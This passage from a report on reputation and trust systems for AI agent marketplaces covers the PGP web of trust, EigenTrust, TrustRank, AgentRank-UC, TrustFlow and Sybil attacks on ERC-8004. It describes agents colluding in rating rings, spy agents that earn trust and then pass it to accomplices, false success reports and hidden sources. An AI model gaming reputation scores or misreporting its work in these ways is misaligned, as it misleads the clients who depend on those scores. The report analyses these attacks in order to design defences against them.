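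Trust does not decay gradually with distance under this rule. A key five steps away can be as valid as a key two steps away, but a key six steps away is not valid at all.

Trust doesn't pass on automatically either. In what the Linux Foundation's *pgp web of trust delegated trust and keyservers* calls the classic trust model, Alice must set a trust level herself for every key owner whose signatures are to count. On a path of five steps, she must therefore have rated all four introducers. Nobody can add to the people she trusts without her consent, so the model avoids Christianson and Harbison's main worry. But it suits a delegation chain poorly, because the firm usually has no opinion about the agents in the middle.

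OpenPGP, the open standard that grew out of PGP, also lets a signer pass trust on through a trust signature, which states a depth and an amount of trust. At depth 0, the signature is an ordinary vouch for the key owner's identity. At depth 1, it also declares the owner a trusted introducer, so people who rely on the signer can accept keys the owner signs. At depth 2, the owner can appoint introducers too. The signer can also limit which identities an introducer is trusted to vouch for, for example to email addresses at one company.

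A similar scheme would suit agents well. The purchasing agent could accept the broker as an introducer of analysts, for market reports only, at depth 1. The analyst's own recommendations of other agents would then not count until the purchasing agent decided otherwise.

### What happened when people used it

A signature shows that someone signed, but not how carefully they checked. Frank Eigler made this complaint in October 2011, when Linux kernel developers were discussing a web of trust of their own, and concluded that the reliable part of the web was "only one hop deep" (Linux Kernel Mailing List, *kernel.org status*, 2011). *A Protocol for Solving Certificate Poisoning for the OpenPGP Keyserver Network* (Wolf and Ortega-Arjona, 2024) reports that in 2016 two GnuPG developers, Neal Walfield and Werner Koch, thought the web could not meaningfully extend beyond friends of friends. Both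 limits are shorter than GnuPG's default of five steps.

The web also relied on public keyservers to circulate signatures. Most of them ran software called SKS. Anyone could upload a signature on anyone else's key without the owner's permission. The servers then copied the signature to one another, and in practice nobody could remove it.

In June 2019 someone flooded the keys of two well-known contributors, Robert J. Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor, with bogus signatures. Gillmor, writing as dkg in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, counted about 55,000 on his key, which came to 17 megabytes, and more than twice as much on Hansen's. For comparison, Wolf and Ortega-Arjona found at most 683 signatures on any key in a curated collection of 909. GnuPG usually could no longer import Gillmor's key from the keyservers. Checking his signature on one software release took 145 seconds of processor time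 on a computer that already held the key, when it normally takes less than one second.

Neal (2019) explained that preventing the attack would require redesigning SKS. In PortSwigger's *Long-feared attack blows apart fragile system of trust*, Hansen said that the design had seemed sound in the early 1990s and that contributors had known about its problems for well over a decade.

On 9 July 2019, *GnuPG 2.2.17 released to mitigate attacks on keyservers* (Koch, 2019) announced that GnuPG would by default ignore all signatures by other people that came from keyservers. In his note on the change, preserved in Arch Linux's *Commit in gnupg/trunk (PKGBUILD self-sigs-only.patch)*, Koch acknowledged that it made keyservers unusable for the web of trust. A new keyserver launched around the same time did not distribute other people's signatures at all, and within weeks the web of trust had lost its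 main means of circulating them.

The flood caused damage because every reader had to handle 55,000 signatures that took the attacker little effort to add. It didn't need to persuade anyone that a false key was genuine, and it couldn't have, since GnuPG's rule gives no weight to signatures from strangers, however many there are. A register of vouches for agents therefore needs a limit on what strangers can add, as well as a sound rule for weighing vouches.

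Wolf and Ortega-Arjona propose that keyservers distribute a signature only after the key's owner has approved it. In their test on a network of five keyservers and 500 keys, the flooding attack failed. But the remedy works for PGP largely because a signature on a key can only help its owner. Ratings of agents can also be bad, and an analyst that could veto the ratings it received would block the bad ones. A better design for agents would let clients post ratings without the rated agent's approval, charge for each posting or cap the number, and send readers only the ratings from vouchers they have selected.

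The Linux kernel still uses a web of trust. According to LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, a developer needs signatures from two other kernel developers to join, and one administrator maintains the collection of keys by hand. LF Decentralized Trust, which backs a replacement, objects that this work doesn't scale and that the web exposes who knows whom. Kleine-König's *The PGP Web of Trust in the kernel and SHA-1* adds that many of the kernel's long-established signatures depend on an algorithm that GnuPG no longer treats as secure. In October 2026, Reed, Gore and Montgomery's *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* proposed replacing the web with cryptographic proofs that a developer is a real person.

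So the web of trust has survived in a fairly small community, for a single kind of vouch, with someone maintaining it. An open market of agents has none of these advantages.

### Multiplying along a path

PGP's trust levels are coarse. They can be refined by giving each link a probability of being sound, meaning that what the agent says on this subject can be trusted. If links fail independently, the probability that a whole path is sound is the product of the probabilities of its links.

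Suppose the purchasing agent consults two brokers and has a referral trust of 0.9 in each. The first broker passes on a vouch for the analyst from a reviewer that is sound 80 per cent of the time. The second passes on a vouch from a different reviewer that is sound 70 per cent of the time. Then:

- first path: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- second path: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- at least one sound path: 1 − (1 − 0.72) × (1 − 0.63) = 0.896

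Now suppose that there is only one broker, and it passes on both reviewers' vouches. Each path still has the same score, but if the broker is unsound, both paths fail together. The right calculation counts the broker once:

0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.9 × 0.94 = 0.846

The chance that the firm has no sound vouch at all has risen from about 10 per cent to about 15 per cent. The error gets much worse with more reviewers. If the broker passed on ten vouches, each 70 per cent sound, treating the paths as independent would put the chance of at least one sound vouch at 0.99995. The right figure is just under 0.9, because no number of reviewers can make up for an unsound broker. The same limit applies one step earlier: if everything the firm hears about the analyst comes through its purchasing agent, it can never be more confident in the analyst than in the purchasing agent's reports.

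Ueli Maurer gave a general method for such cases in *Modelling a Public-Key Infrastructure* (1996). It assigns a probability to each link, goes through every combination of sound and unsound links, and adds up the probabilities of the combinations that leave a sound path. This handles shared introducers correctly without any special rule. But the number of combinations doubles with each link, so 20 links give more than a million.

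*Resilient Authentication Using Path Independence* (Michael Reiter and Stuart Stubblebine, 1998) instead counts the paths that have no introducer in common. The two-broker case has two such paths and the one-broker case has one. This avoids inventing probabilities, and the count is easy to interpret as the number of introducers that would have to be wrong or dishonest before the firm could be misled.

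That meaning depends on the introducers being different parties. Philip Jägenstedt asked whether GnuPG could give a similar guarantee if he marginally trusted every key in the world and required *n* signatures. Gillmor replied that one person can hold many keys, so all *n* signatures might come from the same person (Jägenstedt 2013, *How to find and verify a trust path?*). One party could likewise control several brokers. How much someone could gain by inventing brokers is a separate problem.

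Multiplication is one form of trust decay. A cruder form applies a fixed factor, such as 0.8, at every hop. A firm can use it when it knows nothing about the individual links, but it gives a chain of careful specialists the same score as an equally long chain of strangers.

Any decay rule also gives agents a reason to hide their sources. If the broker presents the reviewer's opinion as its own, one hop disappears and the vouch counts for 0.8 instead of 0.64. The origin label Prakash suggests would expose this only if the broker fills it in honestly.

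### Keeping "unknown" apart from "distrusted"

A single number can't distinguish an agent with a bad record from an agent with no record. Jøsang's subjective logic does so by dividing an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In its usual form, an agent with *r* good results and *s* bad ones gets:

- belief: *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief: *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty: 2 ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

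To turn an opinion into a probability, the firm multiplies the uncertainty by the base rate, which is how often agents of this kind turn out well in general, and adds the result to the belief. If the base rate is 0.5, an analyst with no record has an uncertainty of 1 and a probability of 0.5. An analyst with 49 good reports and 49 bad ones has belief and disbelief of 0.49 each, an uncertainty of 0.02, and also a probability of 0.5. The firm should still treat the two differently, because it would learn a lot from giving the first analyst a trial job and almost nothing from giving the second one.

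To pass an opinion along a chain, Jøsang uses a discounting rule. Suppose five of the broker's past recommendations turned out well and one badly. The purchasing agent's opinion of the broker as a referee is then 0.625 belief, 0.125 disbelief and 0.25 uncertainty. The broker has seen eight good reports from the analyst and no bad ones, so its opinion of the analyst is 0.8, 0 and 0.2. The rule multiplies the broker's belief and disbelief about the analyst by the purchasing agent's belief in the broker, and everything left over becomes uncertainty:

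- belief: 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5
- disbelief: 0.625 × 0 = 0
- uncertainty: 0.125 + 0.25 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5

Doubts about the broker have become uncertainty about the analyst, not distrust of it. This seems right, because an unreliable referee's praise is no evidence that someone is bad at their job. Over a long chain, an opinion therefore approaches "unknown", whereas plain multiplication gives a score that approaches zero, which a careless reader could mistake for a bad review.

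The result still depends on getting the base rate right. The analyst's probability is 0.75 with a base rate of 0.5 and 0.6 with a base rate of 0.2, and the firm may have no idea which rate describes the market for analysts. Subjective logic also doesn't remove the problem of the shared introducer. If the firm merges two opinions that came through one broker as though they were separate evidence, it still counts the broker twice.

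### Where the numbers come from

All these calculations start from a figure for referral trust, such as the 0.9 for the broker. PGP users chose a level themselves, and GnuPG describes the levels in words, without error rates. *Valuation of Trust in Open Networks* (1994), by Thomas Beth, Malte Borcherding and Birgit Klein, improves on this by deriving the figure from experience. Under its formula, after *p* good experiences with an agent and no bad ones, the confidence that the agent's reliability is above α is 1 − α^*p*.

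To be 95 per cent confident that more than 90 per cent of the broker's recommendations are good, the firm would need to see 29 good recommendations in a row. For more than 99 per cent, it would need about 300. A purchasing agent that buys one market report a month would take more than two years to reach 29, and by then the broker may be running on a different model.

The record would also be incomplete, because the firm sees how the analysts the broker recommended performed, but not how those it passed over did. A broker that always names the most famous analyst could build an excellent record without being able to judge analysts.

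The next assumption is that failures are independent. If links on the same path tend to fail together, multiplication makes the path's score too low. Multiplication gives 0.72 here, but the score is 0.8 if the reviewer's vouch is unsound whenever the broker is. If the two are never unsound together, the score is 0.7. Failures shared between paths instead make the combined score too high. In the worst such case, the second path adds nothing, and the firm's score should be 0.72 rather than 0.896.

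The second mistake is more dangerous, and it doesn't show up on a map of who vouched for whom. Two brokers with no introducer in common may still have read the same agent card. They may also be copies of one model, which requires a separate test.

Finally, the firm has to assume that a number from one task holds for another. This was easier for PGP users, because every signature addressed whether a key belonged to a person. But confirming that a key belongs to someone doesn't show how that person will behave. LF Decentralized Trust recounts the XZ attack, in which a fictitious developer spent two years earning the role of maintainer on a popular Linux utility and then used it to plant malware. The two years of good work were no evidence of what the developer would do with more power. Similarly, a referral score that a broker earned on 50-dollar reports may not hold for a 5,000-dollar one.

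When agents mean different things by the same score, the purchasing agent can partly correct for this by checking how many of the analysts that the broker rated 0.9 did good work. If only 60 per cent did, it should read the broker's 0.9 as 0.6. But this requires results from the same kind of task, which are usually scarce.

### When to check the agent directly

Given inputs this poor, more calculation is often a bad use of effort. The firm could instead buy a small sample from the analyst and pay a specialist to mark it. This is worth doing if

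chance that the analyst is unfit × chance that the check finds this out × loss avoided > cost of the check.

In the case with one broker and two reviewers, the score was 0.846, so there is a 15.4 per cent chance that the firm has no sound vouch. If half of all analysts are unfit when nobody reliable has vouched for them, the chance that this one is unfit is about 7.7 per cent. (This assumes that an analyst with a sound vouch is always fit, which overstates how reliable vouches are.) Suppose a bad report would cost the firm 5,000 dollars, and a 100-dollar check would catch 80 per cent of unfit analysts. The check would save 308 dollars on average, which is more than its price, so the firm should buy it. If the firm had used the wrong formula and got 0.896, it would have estimated a saving of about 207 dollars and still bought the check.

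On these figures, the firm can skip the check only if the score is above 0.95. One broker with a referral trust of 0.9 can't raise the score that high, however many reviewers it quotes. Adding a second broker with two similar reviewers of its own would raise the score to 0.976, and the check would no longer be worth its cost. But this holds only if the two brokers are independent. If the firm can't establish that, it should pay the 100 dollars for the check.

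For a small purchase where a bad report could cost only 300 dollars, the check would save about 18 dollars and isn't worth buying. For a data request that costs a few cents, even the calculation probably isn't worth doing.

A direct check has further benefits that the formula leaves out. It replaces the chain with evidence about the analyst itself, which the firm can reuse for later reports as long as the analyst stays the same. It also shows the firm whether the broker's recommendation was good, which is useful because the broker's record contains only six others.

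## Scoring a whole population of agents: EigenTrust and PageRank

So far the firm has worked outward from its own purchasing agent, through a few brokers and reviewers it can name. A marketplace with thousands of agents could instead collect everyone's ratings and compute one score for each agent. The firm could then look up the analyst's score without needing a chain of introducers. Whether it should rely on that score depends on how the marketplace calculates it, and especially on which agents the marketplace assumes are trustworthy at the start.

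### From ratings to scores

The best-known method is EigenTrust, from Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina's *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003). They designed it for file-sharing networks, where people's computers ("peers") downloaded files directly from one another and some sent fake files. The same steps work for agents that hire one another.

Each agent first scores the other agents it has dealt with. The score is the number of good jobs it has received from an agent minus the number of bad ones, with any negative result counted as zero. It then divides each score by the sum of all its scores, so that its ratings add up to 1. Suppose the purchasing agent has had ten good jobs and two bad ones from a first analyst, three good and one bad from a second, and one good and four bad from a third. The differences are 8, 2 and −3, so the ratings are 0.8,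 0.2 and 0.

This last step, normalisation, gives each agent a total of 1 to share among all the agents it rates, so it can't gain influence by handing out enormous ratings. But normalisation also discards information. The third analyst, with its four bad jobs, now looks the same as an analyst that the purchasing agent has never tried. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that the ratings are only relative, so two analysts with equal ratings may both be excellent or both be mediocre.

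Next, the purchasing agent asks the agents it has rated for their own ratings, and weights each answer by its own rating of the agent that gave it. If it gives a broker 0.8 and the broker gives an analyst 0.5, the analyst receives 0.4 by that route, and its score is the sum over all routes. The purchasing agent can then ask the agents that those agents rated. Under fairly mild conditions, every agent that keeps doing this ends up with the same list of scores, whatever ratings it started with. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

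It may help to imagine a visitor who wanders from agent to agent and picks each next agent with a probability equal to the current agent's rating of it. An agent's global score is the share of time the visitor spends there. Two agents that rate only each other would trap this visitor for good, so at every step EigenTrust sends the visitor back to a trusted seed with a fixed probability. (If an agent has given nobody a positive rating, the visitor also goes from there to a seed.) The whole calculation fits in one line:

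t = (1 − a) Cᵀ t + a p

- t is the list of global scores, one for each agent, which add up to 1.
- C is the table of normalised ratings. Its entry in row i and column j is agent i's rating of agent j.
- Cᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, so that multiplying it by t adds up the trust each agent receives.
- a is the restart probability, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the calculation pulls trust back to the seeds.
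- p is the list of restart shares. With four seeds, each seed would normally have 0.25 and every other agent 0.

A computer starts with t equal to p, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the new t, and repeats until the scores stop changing.

EigenTrust uses the same score to indicate how good an agent's files are and to weight that agent's ratings of others. Kamvar and colleagues justify this by arguing that peers who are honest about their files will probably be honest in their ratings too. That may often be true, but using one score for both treats task trust as referral trust, which Jøsang's conditions are meant to prevent.

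### What a tenth of one vouch can buy

In a network of four agents, A, B, X and Y, A is the only seed. A gives all its trust to B. B gives 0.9 of its trust to A and 0.1 to X. X and Y rate only each other.

With a = 0.15, the calculation starts with all the trust at A. After one round, A has 0.15 and B has 0.85. After two rounds, A has 0.800, B has 0.128 and X has 0.072. Y gets a share from the third round on. The table gives the final scores for three values of a.

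| Restart probability a | A | B | X | Y | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.429 | 0.365 | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.207 |
| 0.5 | 0.645 | 0.323 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | never settles | never settles | 1 |

In the first row, X and Y hold 21 per cent of all the trust, although they receive only a tenth of B's vouch from outside the pair. In each round, they gain 0.85 × 0.1 × 0.365, or about 0.031, from B, and the restart removes 15 per cent of whatever they hold. Their share stops rising when the gain equals the loss, at 0.031 ÷ 0.15, or 0.207. With a = 0 the pair loses nothing, so even a small vouch from B eventually moves all the trust to X and Y. After 100 rounds, A and B have about half a per cent left between them.

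The ring's total score doesn't depend on how many agents it contains, so extra identities wouldn't help it here. If X and Y added eight accomplices, the ten of them would still share 0.207, as long as the restart goes only to A and nobody outside the ring vouches for the new members.

But having one accomplice about triples the score X gets from B's vouch. If X were an honest newcomer that gave its trust to A instead of Y, the vouch would give it a score of about 0.038. By trading ratings with Y, X gets 0.112.

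Raising a to 0.5 cuts the ring's share to about 3 per cent, but it also cuts the honest newcomer's score from 0.038 to 0.016. This is because the restart is a form of trust decay, in which each hop away from the seed keeps only 1 − a of the trust. At most 61 per cent survives three hops when a is 0.15, and 12.5 per cent when a is 0.5. A marketplace therefore limits rings by giving less weight to agents far from the seeds, who include most newcomers. A newcomer that nobody has rated scores zero whatever the value of a.

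### Where the restart goes

PageRank, which Google's founders published in 1998 for ranking web pages, is older than EigenTrust and uses nearly the same formula. A link from one page to another counts as a vouch, and each page splits its score equally among the pages it links to. The important difference is that PageRank's p spreads the restart evenly, giving each of the N pages a share of 1/N whether or not anyone has checked it.

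Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, kept the PageRank calculation and changed only the restart, limiting it to pages or sites that a person has inspected and found reputable.

In the four-agent example the change matters more than anything else. If the restart is spread evenly, with a still at 0.15, X and Y together hold 61 per cent instead of 21. If they add eight accomplices, the ring of ten holds 87 per cent. Even without B's vouch it would hold 83 per cent, simply because it makes up ten of the twelve agents. An even restart pays a marketplace's members by headcount, which is a poor idea when anyone can register a new agent for free. (A theorem rules out complete protection from invented identities for any useful score that treats all agents alike, which is one reason some designs measure the flow of trust from a particular agent instead.)

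Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on the roughly 31 million websites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. They sorted the sites by PageRank into 20 bands, drew 50 from each, and checked all 1,000 by hand. Of these, 748 were usable for the comparison, and 135 of those were spam. Spam made up almost 20 per cent of the sites in the second-highest PageRank band and 50 per cent in the ninth and tenth bands. The top five TrustRank bands contained virtually no spam.

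TrustRank works because reputable sites seldom link to spam, but spammers can sometimes get them to. They post links on open message boards, and some set up what Gyöngyi and colleagues call a honey pot, a useful page with hidden links to spam, so that good sites will link to it. An agent could do the same by offering one excellent, cheap service to earn vouches, then vouching for its accomplices.

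TrustRank also could not tell good sites from bad ones if nobody linked to them. More than 13 million sites, over a third of the total, had no incoming links and scored zero. This was tolerable for a search engine because such sites rarely appear near the top of the results. In a young market for agents, most sellers could have nobody vouching for them and so score zero too.

### The file-sharing simulations

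Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust only in simulation, on networks much smaller than a modern marketplace. The usual network had 60 ordinary good peers, 3 trusted seeds and up to about 150 malicious peers. Good peers mistakenly sent a bad file 5 per cent of the time. Malicious peers connected to the best-connected peers to receive many requests. Peers chose 90 per cent of their download sources at random, with probability proportional to the source's global score. The other 10 per cent of choices went to peers with a score of zero, to give newcomers a chance.

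With no scoring system, about 87 per cent of downloads were fake when 40 per cent of the peers were malicious and always sent fakes. EigenTrust reduced this to about 10 per cent, including some fakes that honest peers sent by mistake. The result was about the same when the malicious peers formed a ring and gave all their trust to one another. Kamvar and colleagues attribute this to the seeds, and report that without them a ring greatly raised its members' scores.

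Malicious peers did more harm when they mixed real files with fake ones. In a network with 53 good peers and 20 malicious ones, the most harmful mix was half real and half fake, which made 28 per cent of all downloads fake. This had a drawback for the attackers, who also had to supply real files.

The most worrying strategy for anyone who relies on vouches used what Kamvar and colleagues call spies. These malicious peers served only good files, earned high scores honestly, and then gave all their trust to accomplices that served only fakes. With about 500 good uploads, the spies and their accomplices could get roughly 5,000 fakes downloaded, compared with about 2,500 for the same number of good uploads under the mixed strategy. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of spying, because the spy simulation had 40 malicious peers and the other had 20. Clients have no reason to mark the spies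 down, because the spies never do a bad job. A broker could likewise do perfect work itself and sell its recommendations.

In a network of 20 good peers, Kamvar and colleagues tried always choosing the peer with the highest score. One peer gradually took over nearly all the requests it could answer, and it was a different peer in each run, so early luck decided which one. Choosing peers in proportion to their scores let through no more fakes and kept the busiest peer to 8 per cent of requests. A marketplace that sends every buyer to its top-rated analyst should expect one analyst to take over in the same way.

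Kamvar and colleagues also describe an attack that EigenTrust does not address, in which a peer sends a virus once in every hundred requests, behaves perfectly otherwise, and so would keep a high score. They considered this a minor problem in 2003, when people mostly shared music and films. It matters more for agents, because a single bad payment or leaked file can do enough harm to outweigh ninety-nine good jobs.

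### Versions for AI agents

Researchers have since adapted these methods to agents. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose AgentRank-UC, which calculates two scores with the PageRank formula. The first is for usage, and an agent gains from it when other agents call it often. The second is for competence, and here each call counts for more if the calling agent reports success and high quality, and for less if the work was slow, expensive or risky. Recent calls count more than old ones. The final score is

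usage^m × competence^(1 − m),

rescaled so that all the scores add up to 1, where m is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. Multiplying penalises lopsided agents. With m at 0.5, an agent with 0.16 for usage and 0.01 for competence gets 0.04 before rescaling, while a simple average would give it 0.085.

Krishanamachari and Rajesh tested this in a simulation of 100 agents and three types of task. A ring of five to ten mediocre agents preferentially called one another, which inflated their usage. After 36 rounds, the ring held 14 to 17 per cent of the total score when the ranking used usage alone, 11 to 12 per cent under AgentRank-UC, which combines usage and competence, and 8 to 9 per cent under competence alone. The ten best-ranked agents outside the ring had an average true competence of 0.83 under AgentRank-UC and 0.84 under competence alone. Krishanamachari and Rajesh expect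 usage to help when reports of competence are sparse or noisy, which is plausible, but the ring experiment doesn't show such a benefit.

The more serious problem is that the simulated ring didn't falsify its results. It made extra calls, but the program drew the outcome of each call from the agents' true ability. A real ring would surely report that every job had gone perfectly, which could inflate its usage and competence scores at once. The mathematical guarantee in *Internet 3.0* also assumes that the ring's competence score doesn't rise. The guarantee is weak for usage, because it only caps the ring's share at 86.5 per cent when the ring makes up a tenth of the agents and the restart probability is 0.15. The default restart also gives every agent equal weight, although the design allows a marketplace to favour verified agents.

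Krishanamachari and Rajesh list false success reports as a threat. They propose signing reports, having the agent that received the calls confirm their number, and randomly auditing 1 to 5 per cent of the records. Signatures and confirmations would do little against a ring, because both parties to a call would confirm the same false record. Audits might work, but the simulation didn't include them.

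*TrustFlow*, by Seliuchenko (2026) of the agent company robutler.ai, addresses a different weakness, which is that a vouch about one subject raises an agent's score for everything. It replaces the single score with a list of 384 numbers, similar to an embedding, which represents a text's meaning so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. When one agent hires another for a medical job, the hiring agent passes on mainly the medical part of its reputation. This extends skill-specific trust from an agent's own record to the vouches it gives. Earlier topic-specific versions of PageRank used the same links for every topic and changed only the restart, so they couldn't distinguish a medical vouch from one about coding.

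Seliuchenko tested 50 invented agents in eight fields with ten search queries, measuring for each query the share of the top five results that came from the right field. The share was 78 per cent before any attack. It stayed at 78 when two finance agents boosted each other and pestered well-connected agents in other fields, and when an agent passed its influence through a clean intermediary. It fell to 74 when two medical agents used the same tactics as the finance pair within medicine, and rose to 80 when five finance agents formed a ring.

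An attack that improves the results is a reason to doubt the measure. Ten queries with five results each give 50 results, so a change of 2 percentage points is a single result. Any agent from the right field also counts as correct, so a malicious medical agent could replace an honest one without changing the figure. The attackers' own rankings are better evidence. Two malicious agents that had made 148 outgoing calls still ranked only 39th and 42nd out of 50. This is encouraging, but it comes from one small simulation by the system's designer.

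*TrustFlow* also multiplies the weight of a paid job by 3 and that of an interaction whose content nobody can read by 0.3, so an attacker needs about ten unreadable calls to match one payment. Whether this deters anyone depends on what a payment costs, and two agents with the same owner can pay each other back and forth and lose only the fees. Seliuchenko suggests giving less weight to dealings between agents that share an owner, but the marketplace first has to find out which agents those are.

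The amount of data affected the results more than any of the attacks did. When Seliuchenko increased the number of interactions with readable content from 70 to 156, the share of results from the right field rose from 68 to 78 per cent on a strict count. A new marketplace with few completed jobs will probably produce poor scores whichever formula it uses.

### Who chooses the seeds

The scores depend heavily on the seeds, so somebody has to choose the seeds well. Kamvar and colleagues suggest using very few, such as the network's designers or earliest users, who have little reason to harm a network they helped build. They leave the general question of how to choose seeds to later research.

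Choosing a single bad seed can give a ring a large share of the trust. Suppose the four-agent marketplace has two seeds, A and X, each with half of the restart. X and Y then hold 60 per cent of all the trust, and raising a can no longer eliminate their share, because half of every restart goes to the ring.

Gyöngyi and colleagues give the most detailed account of choosing seeds. They first ranked sites by how many others a person could reach by following links from them, because a seed that links to no other sites can't pass on trust. Many of the top 25,000 were spam, so they kept only the 7,900 or so listed in major web directories. One of them then inspected the top 1,250 by hand and accepted 178. Each accepted site had to be free of spam and belong to an identifiable organisation, such as a university, government body or company, which made it less likely to turn to spam later. The manual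 checking for the project took weeks.

Most of this would carry over to agents. A seed should have an accountable owner, hire other agents often enough to have useful opinions of them, and have shown that it judges them well. The last requirement is harder to check than whether a website is spam. Seeds would also have to be rechecked continually, since an owner can change the model behind a trusted name in an afternoon.

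A marketplace's operator is the obvious party to choose the seeds, but it may also run its own agents or earn commission from some sellers. Kamvar and colleagues point out that seeds can stay anonymous. Anonymity protects them from bribes and attacks, but it also prevents the firm from checking whether they belong to the operator's friends. At a minimum, the firm should ask who picks the seeds, by what rule, and what share of the restart goes to agents the operator owns.

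The firm could also be its own seed. If the operator publishes the ratings, the firm can run the calculation with the whole restart on its purchasing agent, as with A in the example. The scores then measure how much trust reaches each agent from the firm itself, and no outsider can join the seeds. But if the purchasing agent has dealt with only two brokers, everything the firm learns will come through those two. Krishanamachari and Rajesh mention caller-specific restarts as a possible extension of AgentRank-UC.

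### What one number leaves out

Suppose the firm looks up X and finds a score of 0.112. The scores of all the agents add up to 1, so if the marketplace doubled in size, a typical score would halve without any agent getting worse. The firm therefore can't treat 0.112 as the probability that X is fit for the job, or use it in the earlier formula for deciding whether to pay for a direct check. As with a broker's ratings, it would first have to find out how often agents in each score band do good work, for example by testing some from each.

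The score also doesn't show how much it depends on one voucher. X's score would be zero without B's tenth of a vouch. A marketplace could easily show this by recalculating each agent's score without its most important outside supporter and publishing both figures. An agent whose score falls from 0.112 to zero needs a closer look, while one whose score falls only to 0.09 has broader support.

EigenTrust also counts a client's negative balance as zero, so an analyst with one satisfied client and twenty dissatisfied ones receives the same trust from its clients as an analyst with only the one satisfied client. *TrustFlow* addresses this with optional negative ratings for spam or malicious behaviour. In its simulation, flagging two malicious agents cut their reputation by 60 to 66 per cent. But competitors can file false flags, and Seliuchenko notes that the defence depends on accurate and timely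 flags.

The other large omission is subject matter. Chishti and colleagues criticise blockchain-based AI platforms for using single figures, such as the number of tokens an agent holds, that don't show what kind of work the agent did.

Finally, an agent may treat the firm differently from everyone else. Kamvar and colleagues suggest that each peer mix the global score with its own ratings, so it can avoid a peer that serves others well but serves it badly. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) uses no global score. Each agent keeps its own reputation table, in which other agents' testimony can adjust first-hand evidence but not overwhelm it. This is a sensible rule for agents that work together every day, like the teams of five in that paper's main comparisons. It helps the firm less with the analyst, because the firm has no first-hand evidence about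 an agent it has never hired.

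## Limiting what fake identities can gain

A marketplace's ratings are much less useful if one person can write most of them. Registering a new agent is quick and cheap, so someone could run a thousand agents that all praise one another. Multiple identities secretly controlled by one party are called Sybil identities. The name comes from *The Sybil Attack* (2002), by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, which examined whether a large computer network can keep them out.

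Douceur concluded that a system can't in practice stop one party from posing as many unless some authority checks identities. Suppose a marketplace makes every applicant solve a hard puzzle. An attacker with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest applicant can solve a hundred puzzles at once and get in a hundred times. If applicants may solve their puzzles at different times, the attacker can keep reusing the same computers, and there is no limit on how many identities it can get in. Vouching doesn't solve the problem either. If the marketplace admits anyone whom three members vouch for, an attacker who gets three identities in can use them to admit as many more as it likes.

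Some systems depend implicitly on an authority. Douceur's example is a storage network that identifies computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relies on whoever assigns the addresses. A marketplace that accepts only agents owned by registered companies would similarly rely on company registers. That would make identities more expensive, but one person could still obtain several by owning several companies.

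The alternative is to let fake identities in and choose a scoring rule that gives them little to gain.

### Why a score can't treat everyone alike

A scoring rule is symmetric if it looks only at the pattern of ratings, so that renaming the agents changes nothing. This sounds fair, but Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric rule is Sybil-proof. (The exceptions are useless rules, such as giving every agent the same score.)

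Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 agents, and agent X is in last place. X's owner registers 1,000 new agents, one for each existing agent, and has them rate one another just as the real agents do. If the real purchasing agent rated the real broker 0.8, the fake purchasing agent rates the fake broker 0.8. The marketplace now consists of two identical halves. A symmetric rule scores both halves the same way, so the fake copy of the top agent gets the same score as the real one. X's owner now has an agent tied for first, even though no honest agent has vouched for it.

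PageRank with an even restart is symmetric, so this attack works on it. A rule can avoid the attack only by giving some agents a special role, such as trusted seeds, or by computing scores from one particular buyer's point of view. Even that may not be enough, since EigenTrust has seeds and a single accomplice still about tripled X's score in the earlier example.

### What happened on *ERC-8004*

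*ERC-8004* lets almost anyone rate an agent. The contract blocks only ratings from the accounts of the agent's owner and operators, who can get around this by opening another account. The contract can return a plain average of the ratings, but the standard warns that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks and lets each reader decide which reviewers to count.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers every registration and rating on three blockchains, from the standard's launch in early 2026 to 13 May 2026.

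| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Share of rated agents with no valid rating once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving an agent's average across 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

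The cost is so low because most agents have only a few ratings, and a new rating costs only a transaction fee. With ratings capped at 100, an agent with *n* ratings and an average of *m* needs

*n* × (90 − *m*) ÷ (100 − 90)

extra ratings of 100 to reach 90, rounded up. For two ratings that average 85, the answer is one. The median agent on each chain also needed just one. On Base, the median agent with traceable income had received 0.70 dollars, about 259 times the cost of the attack.

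The real contract doesn't cap ratings at 100, so a single rating can do even more damage. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Cheng and Friedman's attack is affordable too. Copying a marketplace of 1,000 agents with five ratings each would take 5,000 ratings, which would cost about $13.50 in fees on Base, plus the cost of registering the agents.

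The shares of flagged reviewers depend on how the researchers identified Sybil identities, but these costs don't. A new blockchain account normally needs money from another account before it can do anything, so the researchers traced each reviewer to the account that first funded it, then to that account's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers that shared a source, including across blockchains.

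This method can flag honest people. If two strangers withdraw money from the same exchange, the exchange's account may be the first funder of both, and the study doesn't mention excluding exchanges. A company that opens and funds accounts for its customers would also make them look like one party. The study does describe the groups as "candidate" campaigns.

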